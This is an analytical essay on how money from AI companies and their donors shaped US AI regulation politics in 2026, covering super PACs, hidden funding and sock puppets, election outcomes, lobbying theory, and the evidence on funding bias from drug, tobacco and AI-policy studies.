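1. Patrick Hynes, who runs a Republican public relations firm called Novus Public Affairs, wrote or shared two of the four posts on X that linked to the site.
2. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client.
3. Moffatt, who founded Targeted Victory, co-leads Leading the Future.

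None of this shows that Leading the Future paid for the site. Only about 15% of its articles concerned AI, while others favoured drug companies, the cryptocurrency industry and Republican Senate candidates. This suggests that a public relations firm was working for several clients, and Leading the Future may or may not have been one of them. Futurism described the connection as "not a smoking gun", but Johnston's headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. Almost nobody seems to have read the site, but it was set up to let in programs that collect text for AI models, so it may have been meant for those models as well as for people.

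Build American AI has boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them, or about a dollar each. Advocacy groups of every kind build mailing lists this way, and the supporters are presumably real people, but calling them "grassroots" is misleading.

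Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a much larger set of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have shut down. The accounts' attacks on chip export limits suited Nvidia, but that doesn't show that Nvidia paid for the accounts.

In a milder way, both supporters and opponents of AI rules obscure who is speaking. A viewer of an ad from Defending Our Values or Jobs and Democracy, two of Public First's super PACs, couldn't guess from the name that its donors care about AI. The same is true of Think Big and American Mission, on the opponents' side.

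### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI that drew 173 million views. Many lawmakers then began calling for regulation. Almost immediately, many accounts on X began attacking people who issue such warnings, often accusing them of being paid agents of a campaign to benefit Anthropic and OpenAI.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, and charted how often each appeared. People had used versions of these arguments for a long time, but all nine became much more common after the resignation.

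Johnston concluded that accounts with ties to the White House and the AI industry had produced and amplified much of the backlash. These included the accounts of Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He also found that commentators with no known industry ties had posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as hype from AI companies.

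This shows who took part, but not that anybody organised them. The posts would also have surged if thousands of people had reacted separately to the same news. Johnston selected the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A similar search among supporters of AI rules that week would probably have found many people who work for safety groups.

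Most participants with industry ties weren't hiding, either. When Andreessen Horowitz posts under its own name, its followers know who is speaking. Johnston alleges that the backlash was coordinated, but even if he is right, it was mostly an open campaign by people with obvious interests.

### Who investigates whom

The Midas Project, which Tom's Hardware identifies as an AI safety nonprofit, also runs Model Republic, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). So one small organisation helped to uncover the sock puppets and produced the reports on Acutus, Urban Legend, the Nvidia accounts and the September backlash. Johnston also has a personal grievance, because he says an anonymous account from the same political operation had targeted him. A reader who praised his article on Acutus added that Model Republic should say who funds it. The request is fair,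 since Model Republic exposes other people's funders.

Others who investigate the opponents have leanings as well:

- **Campaign Legal Center** lives on grants and donations and litigates for stricter disclosure. Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the FEC, founded it.
- **Tech Oversight Project** campaigns against large technology companies and started with money from the Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay created. It describes Leading the Future as funded by OpenAI and Palantir, although the filings name Brockman and a company belonging to a co-founder of Palantir.
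- **Transformer** is a publication of the Tarbell Center, so some of its money comes from the philanthropists whom Sacks and others criticise.
- **Wired** belongs to Condé Nast, which signed a deal in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI. That gives its owner a small reason to go easy on the company.

Those who investigate the supporters mostly lean the other way. The Washington Examiner, which published Crozier's article, is a conservative outlet owned by the billionaire Philip Anschutz's media company. Foundation for Freedom Online campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry. Its director, Mike Benz, worked in the State Department during Trump's first term. The foundation collects donations through an account in the name of the Institute for Citizen-Focused Service.

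An investigator's leaning affects where they look more than whether the documents they find are genuine. Anyone can read the Utah filing or the records of the committees' payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge. The leaning matters more when a watchdog makes claims that go beyond the documents, as Johnston did about Acutus's funding and Bass did about METR supposedly being on Anthropic's payroll.

### How the two sides compare

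| What is hidden | Opponents of AI rules | Supporters of AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave | Donors to Build American AI and Innovation Council Action (documented) | Most donors to Public First Action (documented); the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares (admitted) |
| Who received the money | $10.7 million paid to two Delaware companies (documented), which may be shells (alleged) | No comparable case known |
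| Who is speaking | Influencers (documented), sock puppets (partly admitted), Acutus (alleged) | Influencers who promoted three cautious articles (alleged, with the client unknown) |

Donors who support regulation are probably harder to identify than those who oppose it. Public First Action appears to have about three times as much money from unknown sources as Build American AI, though the opponents' total could be larger if Innovation Council Action has a large budget. Public First Action could clear up where its money comes from by publishing a list of its donors, as Transformer has urged the safety PACs to do.

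The opponents are less transparent about their contractors, even if the FEC decides that their arrangement was legal. No one has shown that voters face the same obstacle when they read Public First's super PAC reports.

The two sides differ most in how hard it is to see who is speaking for them, and the investigators' leanings can't easily explain all of that difference. Crozier and Foundation for Freedom Online had a strong motive to expose fake accounts or secret payments to influencers among the supporters, but they wrote mainly about grants and associations. They may not have looked for hidden speakers, because finding them takes technical work like Dowdell's with tracking links. Dowdell has published his data, so a critic of the supporters could start by finding out who paid to promote the three cautious articles.

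## Does one side's money cancel the other's in elections and lobbying?

In the 2026 elections the two sides spent broadly similar sums on candidates, and there is little sign that either side's money decided many races. But the spending did not necessarily cancel out, because advertisements that fail to sway voters can still frighten legislators. A legislator who fears both sides may avoid the subject, which leaves current law in place.

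### What similar spending would imply

Economists often analyse such fights with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A side that spends $3 million against $1 million has a 75% chance. If both sides double their spending, their donors pay twice as much and the chances stay the same.

The model also predicts how much each side will spend. Suppose that winning is worth $100 million to the first side and $10 million to the second, and that they spend x and y million dollars. The first side's expected profit, in millions, is 100x/(x + y) − x. It keeps spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when 100y/(x + y)² = 1. For the second side, the condition is 10x/(x + y)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if x is ten times y, so spending is proportional to stakes.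 The first side spends about $8.3 million and the second about $0.8 million, which gives the first a 91% chance of winning.

The two sides' money cancels only when winning is worth the same to both. If it were worth $100 million to each side, each would spend $25 million and they would end up with even odds, the same odds as if neither had spent anything.

By the same reasoning, two sides that spend nearly the same amount should have nearly the same stake. Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker, counts $44.4 million of election spending by super PACs that support AI rules and $27.9 million by those that oppose them. The opponents' figure is probably too low. Leading the Future's network had spent $26.3 million by June 22, and it spent about $10 million more on the general election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That makes about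 $36 million. Adding the supporters' $44.4 million brings the total to about $81 million, close to the $79 million that a separate tracker, Tech Influence Watch, recorded across 68 House and Senate seats.

Taken literally, the model then implies that the supporters' stake is about a fifth larger than the opponents'. Anthropic's fortune is large enough to make that possible, but its gifts may not pay for elections.

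Many donors to the supporters' election work probably gave for reasons other than profit. The model allows for this, because the value of winning can include the good a donor believes it would do for the world. In that case, though, similar spending isn't evidence of similar financial interests. Free riding may also hold down the opponents' total, since two investors and one executive paid for most of a campaign that could benefit a whole industry.

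The election totals leave out federal lobbying, Meta's state committees, and Anthropic's gifts for policy work. Technology and AI companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to a count by the research group Issue One that Quartz reported. That figure isn't limited to AI, so nobody can combine all this money into one total for each camp.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

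The two networks fought most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat that Jerrold Nadler was leaving. In November 2025, Leading the Future had picked Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, as its first target. Weigel (2025) noted in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was then far from leading a crowded field, and thought the attention helped him.

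Leading the Future eventually spent $8.1 million against Bores and the Public First network spent $13.2 million supporting him, which add up to the $21.3 million that Sledge reports. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reaches $27 million by counting $19 million from all the super PACs that backed Bores because of AI safety. The extra $6 million or so came from groups outside the Public First network, probably including Dream NYC, which Gage lists as an ally funded by staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

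Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed, won with 39% of the vote, a few thousand votes ahead of Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But he did have a rich supporter in Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who had contributed $10 million.

If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the AI money, Bores would have had a 70% chance, or 51% counting Bloomberg's $10 million against him. His loss to Lasher, who was the favourite anyway, can't by itself refute a prediction of that kind. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million, but the outcome probably barely changed how the district's representative would vote on AI, because Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and promised to pursue the same agenda.

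The money may have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these committees are partly "sending a signal" to them. Leading the Future warns politicians that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry will become a target, while Public First promises to defend whoever does.

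The warning lost some force in New York. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future didn't claim credit for Bores's defeat when asked about it, and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A news article reposted by Encode AI cites an unnamed person familiar with the network's strategy, who thought the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale.

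Encode's Nathan Calvin says the backlash against the attacks lifted Bores to within reach of the seat. Bot Mutiny relays an interview in which Bores similarly argued that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". They may be right, but Bores also had $19 million of supportive advertising, and nobody can tell how much of his rise came from that rather than the backlash.

### The November results

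After the general election, headlines reported that the crypto and AI industries had spent $250 million and lost most of the close races. The figure came from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White counted $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races that news organisations had called by the next morning. More than $64 million of crypto money went into the Ohio Senate race alone, which Sherrod Brown won, so the $74.7 million mostly reflects crypto spending and is very weak evidence about AI spending.

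For the AI groups alone, these were the most notable results, according to Gage:

| Group | Position on AI rules | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Opposes | Safe seats, and Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida) | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |
| Public First network | Supports | Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener; Republican Pete Ricketts | Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer |
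| Guardrails Alliance | Supports | All five candidates it opposed lost | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Supports | All six candidates it opposed lost | None |

Leading the Future spent the most on Graham, who had filled the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham. The total was $4.8 million according to Stan, though other tallies are as low as $3.2 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually elects Republicans comfortably. The network also spent about $590,000 on Flint. The $509,000 it spent on Buckhout went to her primary, which she won. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that also promotes AI, spent about $2 million supporting Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

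These sums look small compared with the spring's. Sledge found that most of the primary spending went to races whose outcome was in doubt, largely because of Bores, but that contested general election races had received only 5% of direct spending by late October. Leading the Future ended the year with just over $20 million unspent.

Public First says that it spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. The $63 million must include policy advertising and other work, because all the super PACs on its side together reported only $44.4 million in election spending. Public First's co-leader Brad Carson said afterwards, "We showed our might", and the group called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future described its work as a multi-election effort and said that "2028 will show who actually cares". Sam Altman,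 OpenAI's chief executive, had said more bluntly in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Both accounts overstate the money's importance. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. The table names 13 candidates whom the two networks supported, and knowing only each candidate's party was enough to predict every result except Ricketts's. The Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in safe seats would break this pattern if included, but they didn't need help. In Florida's 25th district the networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat won there too.

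The perfect records of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together deserve the same caution. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so their 11 victories involve ten people, nine of them Republicans. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in a Los Angeles district. That makes his defeat better evidence for Guardrails than its other four victories, but White still listed the race as too close to call the next morning.

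*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, called AI's influence on the congressional results "unclear", even though the Center had an obvious reason to claim the election as a victory. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living.

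### How to get a 92% win rate

A political committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the crypto network, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's tracker counts a race as competitive if professional forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party.

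A fairer measure would compare a committee's wins with what forecasters expected before it spent anything. Suppose a committee backs 20 candidates, ten with a 95% chance of winning and ten with a 50% chance. On average, 14.5 of them would win without its help. If 14 win, the committee can advertise a 70% success rate even though its candidates did slightly worse than expected. This comparison also has a weakness, because committees sometimes rush money to an ally whose private polls look bad. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, describes the spending on Graham this way, as the work of an industry desperate to keep its allies.

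### When advertising persuades voters

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman avoided this problem by collecting experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters chosen at random and left others alone. Their 2018 paper, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 such experiments. The best estimate of contact's effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer, and a leaflet is unlikely to change that.

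The effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Contacting voters many months before a general election sometimes worked, but the effect had usually faded by the time people voted. Most of the experiments tested leaflets, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied television advertising in two decades of elections and found that running more ads than an opponent wins some votes, and that the effect is larger in less prominent races than in presidential ones.

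This makes the AI networks' focus on primaries look sensible. In a November race between a Democrat and a Republican, the networks' advertisements probably offset each other mainly because neither side's have much effect. An unanswered campaign is more dangerous in a primary, and Public First's reply to the attacks on Bores may well have helped him, even though he lost.

Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertising that "largely avoided" AI. Voters who saw advertisements from both networks would therefore not have heard the arguments for and against AI rules.

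### Lobbying that answers lobbying

Lobbyists address a much smaller audience, and they often spend their time with legislators who already agree with them. *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), by David Austen-Smith and John Wright, proposes that a group has little need to visit a friendly legislator until the other side does, and then visits to keep the legislator's support. They tested this on the groups that lobbied senators over Robert Bork's 1987 nomination to the Supreme Court, and found support for it. Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech replied in 1996 that the evidence also fitted other explanations. Groups also work with their allies to plan strategy and supply them with arguments.

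If Austen-Smith and Wright are right, a lot of lobbying cancels out. Each side pays to bring a legislator back to the vote they would have cast without any lobbying, and neither can safely stop. Some of the AI dispute fits this pattern. Kovacevich believes that Leading the Future was formed because Anthropic was promoting state laws, and Public First then organised to counter Leading the Future. The number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. If most of the newcomers were lobbying to counter one another, the increase could have changed few votes.

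But one side can answer the other's lobbying only if it has access to officials. Industry took part in 86% of the European Commission's high-level meetings on AI in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, so other groups seldom had such a meeting without a company present. The figures don't show how often companies met officials without other groups present.

The broadest evidence comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), in which Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington, chosen at random from those that lobbyists were working on. They found only a weak connection between a side's resources and its success, partly because rich organisations rarely all lined up on one side. Large companies often opposed each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic do on some bills.

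The other reason was the strength of the status quo. On most of the issues, policy hadn't changed after four years. A new law has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Tullock's model can include this advantage. If a dollar spent defending current law is as effective as two dollars spent trying to change it, a challenger who matches the defender's budget has a one-in-three chance of winning instead of an even one.

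Wealthy groups can do well by preventing change, because current law already reflects who had power when legislators wrote it. A study that follows only new proposals would miss that advantage, so Baumgartner and his colleagues didn't conclude that money is harmless.

Both sides want Congress to change the status quo on AI, and both have so far lost. The companies spent $50 million on lobbying, but Congress twice in five months rejected the ban on state AI rules that many of them wanted. Opposition from Republican governors probably mattered more than any rival lobbyist. Supporters of regulation haven't won a binding federal law either. State laws remain in force in the meantime. Rogelberg is right to call the position unsettled, because a slow Congress suits Leading the Future while a patchwork of state rules suits Anthropic and Public First.

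### Legislators who say nothing

Election results and roll-call votes don't show the bills that legislators decided not to sponsor. Suppose a committee spends $8 million attacking one candidate, and 20 legislators elsewhere drop their plans for a strict AI law in response. The committee has spent $400,000 per legislator, which is little by its own standards. But the public record would show only the one race, and the candidate the committee attacked may have won it.

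Some observers expect the money to influence Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) quotes Paul Jorgensen, a campaign finance researcher at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, as saying that the AI committees' money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". Michael Beckel, who studies money in politics, told KERA News (2026) that such spending helps decide "who is at the table" when Congress writes a law. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quotes a prediction that "in a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing". These are informed opinions, not counts of legislators who changed their minds.

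There is also evidence that candidates have not generally stayed silent about regulating technology companies. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding these companies to account, spending perhaps $60 million. It found two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won a state Senate race in June after months of defying the White House over an AI transparency bill.

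Tech Oversight wants Democrats to believe that this message wins, so it has a reason to count generously. Its advertisements were also mostly about data centres, the cost of living and Washington's closeness to billionaires. A candidate can attack Elon Musk on television and still avoid sponsoring a bill on frontier models. Counting the politicians who spoke also doesn't show how many kept quiet.

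Researchers could test whether fear of the committees deters members of Congress from sponsoring strict bills by comparing members who are retiring with similar colleagues who face a primary. If it does, the retiring members should be more willing to sponsor such bills. The gap should have widened after August 2025, when Leading the Future launched, and narrowed after Bores's near miss. White argues that Fairshake's defeats have made it much less frightening. The same may now be true of Leading the Future, although its $20 million in the bank is still a reason for a vulnerable member to be careful.

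Supporters of AI rules use deterrence too. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic", so that a candidate fears the industry's help as much as its attacks. This could offset Leading the Future's threat for a politician who was going to take a position anyway. Other politicians will see danger in both positions and take neither. For them the threats add up instead of cancelling, and their silence in practice helps keep current law in place.

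### Who is missing from the contest

Tullock's model has two players, and most reporting on AI money also describes two sides, neither of which is the public. Campaign Legal Center argues that when one industry's leaders dominate the debate about their own regulation, they drown out everyone else, and it makes no exception for Anthropic. Even if the two networks' efforts cancelled exactly, legislators would still have spent the year on the questions that AI companies and their critics consider important, such as audits of frontier models and preemption of state laws.

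Voters were concerned about data centres, an issue that neither big network had made its cause. On election day they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and the industry lost 40. Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre in their own area, mostly because of its effects on the environment and their quality of life. Electricity bills are not among the priorities that Public First shares with Anthropic.

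Money from outside the AI companies filled part of the gap. Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, draws on Democratic donors, and Guardrails Alliance is backed by the teachers' unions. Neither group's interests depend on an AI company's share price. People with no organisation behind them, such as freelance translators losing work to AI, still had nobody spending money for them.

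## Does funding change what people say, or only who gets heard?

Researchers have repeatedly found that industry-funded drug and tobacco studies reach conclusions that suit the funder more often than other studies do. Recent studies of AI policy have mostly looked at other questions, such as who brings evidence to regulators and how companies seek influence.

A funding effect can arise because money changes what its recipients conclude, or because funders select people who already hold a view and help them be heard more often.

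### How sincere people can add up to a biased debate

Suppose 100 economists study a proposed AI rule. Thirty think it would cost many jobs and 70 think it wouldn't, and each publishes one article a year. A company that dislikes the rule then gives ten of the 30 enough staff to publish five articles a year each. The 30 worried economists now publish 70 articles a year, as many as the other 70 economists. Half of the published articles warn of heavy job losses, though only 30% of the economists expect them.

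Nobody in this example has lied or changed their mind. If a journalist asked the ten whether the company had influenced their views, they could truthfully say no. So a promise of editorial independence addresses only half of the worry about funding. The Tarbell Center makes such a promise, but its funders still help decide how many reporters cover the dangers of AI.

Opponents of AI rules don't need to change anyone's mind either. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that courts can handle AI with existing law on fraud, negligence and contracts, and that new statutes tend to protect the largest companies. The main ideas come from Friedrich Hayek and Richard Epstein, who developed them decades before companies sold chatbots. A donor who wanted more of this argument could fund more work by law professors who already agree with it.

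Build American AI paid influencers, a cruder case in which the money probably changed what they said but not necessarily what they thought.

Comparing what people wrote before and after their first grant is the simplest way to tell whether the money changed their views or the funder chose them for views they already held. If they held the same view all along, the money probably didn't create it, but may have preserved it. A researcher who would have lost interest in a theory after three years may keep defending it for ten if doing so provides an income, and a comparison of old and new articles would show no change.

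A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. Foundations often score applications and fund those above a cut-off, and applicants close to it on either side should be much alike. If the two groups' conclusions diverge over the next few years, the grant is the likely cause. If their views stay the same but the funded group publishes twice as much, the money has amplified those views. Internal documents can also settle the question in a particular case, though companies rarely release them willingly.

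### What 8,000 drug trials show

Drug trials are an unusually good place to look for a funding effect. Most reports name the sponsor, and researchers can compare many similar trials of the same class of drug, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues combined 75 papers that made such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence, published their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*.

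Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (uncertainty range 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Only four papers compared findings about side effects, which is too few to give a useful answer.

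The industry's studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment, so careless methods don't seem to explain the gap. But a sponsor can still influence a trial through the question it asks, the way it analyses the data and the results it chooses to publish, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For example, a trial that compares a new drug with too small a dose of an old one can pass every standard check and still make the new drug look better than it is.

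Company-funded trials may also succeed more often for an innocent reason. Companies may be selecting drugs rather than people, by paying for large trials mainly when a drug has done well in small ones.

The Cochrane review also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with the studies' own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate for other studies. Good drugs can't easily explain this, because a better drug should improve the results and the conclusions together. The mismatch suggests that some authors described disappointing results too kindly, though only six papers measured it, and a sponsor could have picked authors who were already optimistic.

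Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017) that the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. The review itself was more cautious, rating the quality of its evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. There is little doubt that the gap exists, but it is much less clear how sponsors produce it.

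Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 of the most cited industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors cite successful treatments more than failed ones.

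### What tobacco companies bought

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero studied 106 reviews of the research on passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%).

Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to reach that conclusion (94% against 13%). A BMJ news report, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, said they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is an odds ratio. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives about 94, which fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for the articles' quality, topic, date and peer-review status.

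A sevenfold difference is still very large, and better data can't explain it, because all the reviewers could read the same published studies. But Barnes and Bero couldn't tell whether the industry had changed these authors' minds or had sought out sceptics. Readers at the time couldn't ask which had happened, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them.

Lawsuits later forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which revealed more about their methods. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* describes a project that the industry designed to head off limits on smoking at work. R.J. Reynolds was closely involved in designing and running it but never clearly disclosed this. The researchers combined measurements from workplaces that restricted smoking and workplaces that didn't, and reported that people breathed in little smoke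 at work compared with at home.

Money shaped the finding itself in the 16 Cities Study, where a different presentation of the same data showed significant exposure to smoke at work. An average can hide such exposure. If 80 offices ban smoking and have no smoke, while 20 allow it and have a smoke level of 10, the average is 2, which sounds harmless but describes none of the 100 offices.

The industry also used claims already in circulation. In June 1986 The Times of London ran the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and said the study behind it involved more than 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that the relevant result rested on 47 married lung cancer patients who had never smoked, so few that the study was compatible with anything from half to 2.4 times the normal risk. The industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was exploiting the newspaper's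 mistake within three days.

When Massachusetts wanted cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris worked through allied groups to oppose the rules. *Hiding in the Shadows*, an account of that campaign, recommends requiring everyone who makes a public submission, including groups with business members, to declare their interests.

The pattern has continued with e-cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications, in which 95% of the studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 8% of those with tobacco funding. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked whether it should limit flavoured e-cigarettes. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) analysed key comments from both sides and found that opponents of regulation relied more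 than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed and had conflicts of interest. The study compared people by position rather than by funding, so it doesn't show that money caused the difference in the quality of their evidence.

### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study for AI. It uses comments that companies, universities and others sent to US federal agencies. The researchers chose 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. The agencies had received 13,698 comments on them. Removing mass mailings, attachments and anything shorter than two pages left 2,664 comments and excluded most of those from individuals. The researchers then used AI models to extract the citations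 and sort them by type.

Long comments contain more citations, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. This table gives the number of citations relative to a business comment, so 2 means twice as many:

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2 (uncertain) |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 (uncertain) |
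| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1 (uncertain) | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The uncertain figures could easily be due to chance. So of universities, government bodies and civil society groups, the evidence of citing more law is clear only for civil society groups, although Tran and colleagues write in their summary that all three cited significantly more research and law. Trade associations also cited far more law than the companies they often represent. The researchers suggest a division of labour, in which a company relies on websites in its own comment and its trade association makes the legal case.

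These results count against one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm a regulator with technical material that nobody else can match. At least in public comments on AI, companies supplied less documented evidence than almost any other group. Tran and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based" policy.

They also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. They expected businesses to do this most, because an earlier study had found that pattern in the food industry. But they found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 56% cited themselves at least once, and 38 made 55% of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

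About 42% of the research that commenters cited was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and all types of commenter relied on them to a similar degree. But when commenters cited their own research, preprints made up 64% of it for businesses, compared with 49% for civil society groups and 39% for universities. The researchers treat this difference as a lead for further work, since it rests on only 117 citations by businesses. By their count, universities cited their own research far more than businesses did (40% of the research they cited, against 16%), even though the researchers write that businesses "most often refer to their own research".

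Using the political scientist Roger Pielke's terms, Tran and colleagues call business commenters "issue advocates", who narrow a regulator's options, and civil society groups "honest brokers", who widen them. The data aren't enough to justify these labels, because the researchers didn't record which policies a comment favoured or how it used its sources. A civil society group could cite 50 papers that all support the same rule, and a company may know from its own accounts what a rule would cost but have nothing to cite for it.

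The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study the context of each citation, that many of the websites could contain almost anything, and that they couldn't tell whether the citations influenced regulators. The study also can't show a funding effect, because it sorted commenters by type of organisation, not by funder. A think tank funded mainly by gifts from AI companies and a safety group funded mainly by grants from Coefficient Giving would normally both count as civil society.

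Adding the funders would be slow. The study *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework* noted that the FDA didn't ask people commenting on its plans for AI in medical devices to declare their interests, and recommended that it start doing so.

### How AI companies seek influence

Public comments are only one channel of influence, and perhaps a minor one. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before either camp had an AI super PAC. When asked which channels mattered most, experts in 15 interviews mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which questions policymakers consider at all. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews,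 academic capture (influence over researchers) in 10, and control over the information policymakers receive in 9. The industry's prestige and its influence on the media each came up in 7.

Several of these channels work without changing what anyone believes. For example, a company can persuade a committee to hold a hearing on competition with China instead of one on audits, and every witness can still say what they think. Academic capture is harder to classify, because a company can fund professors who already agree with it or gradually win over those it funds.

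The counts record what experts believed, and the interviewer had shown them a list of channels to choose from. Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, which had a grant from Coefficient Giving, so the study is linked to money on one side of the dispute. Its findings were fairly restrained, though. Most interviewees did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy, and their main worry was that rules would be too weak or would never arrive. Two years later, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) was much harsher, describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

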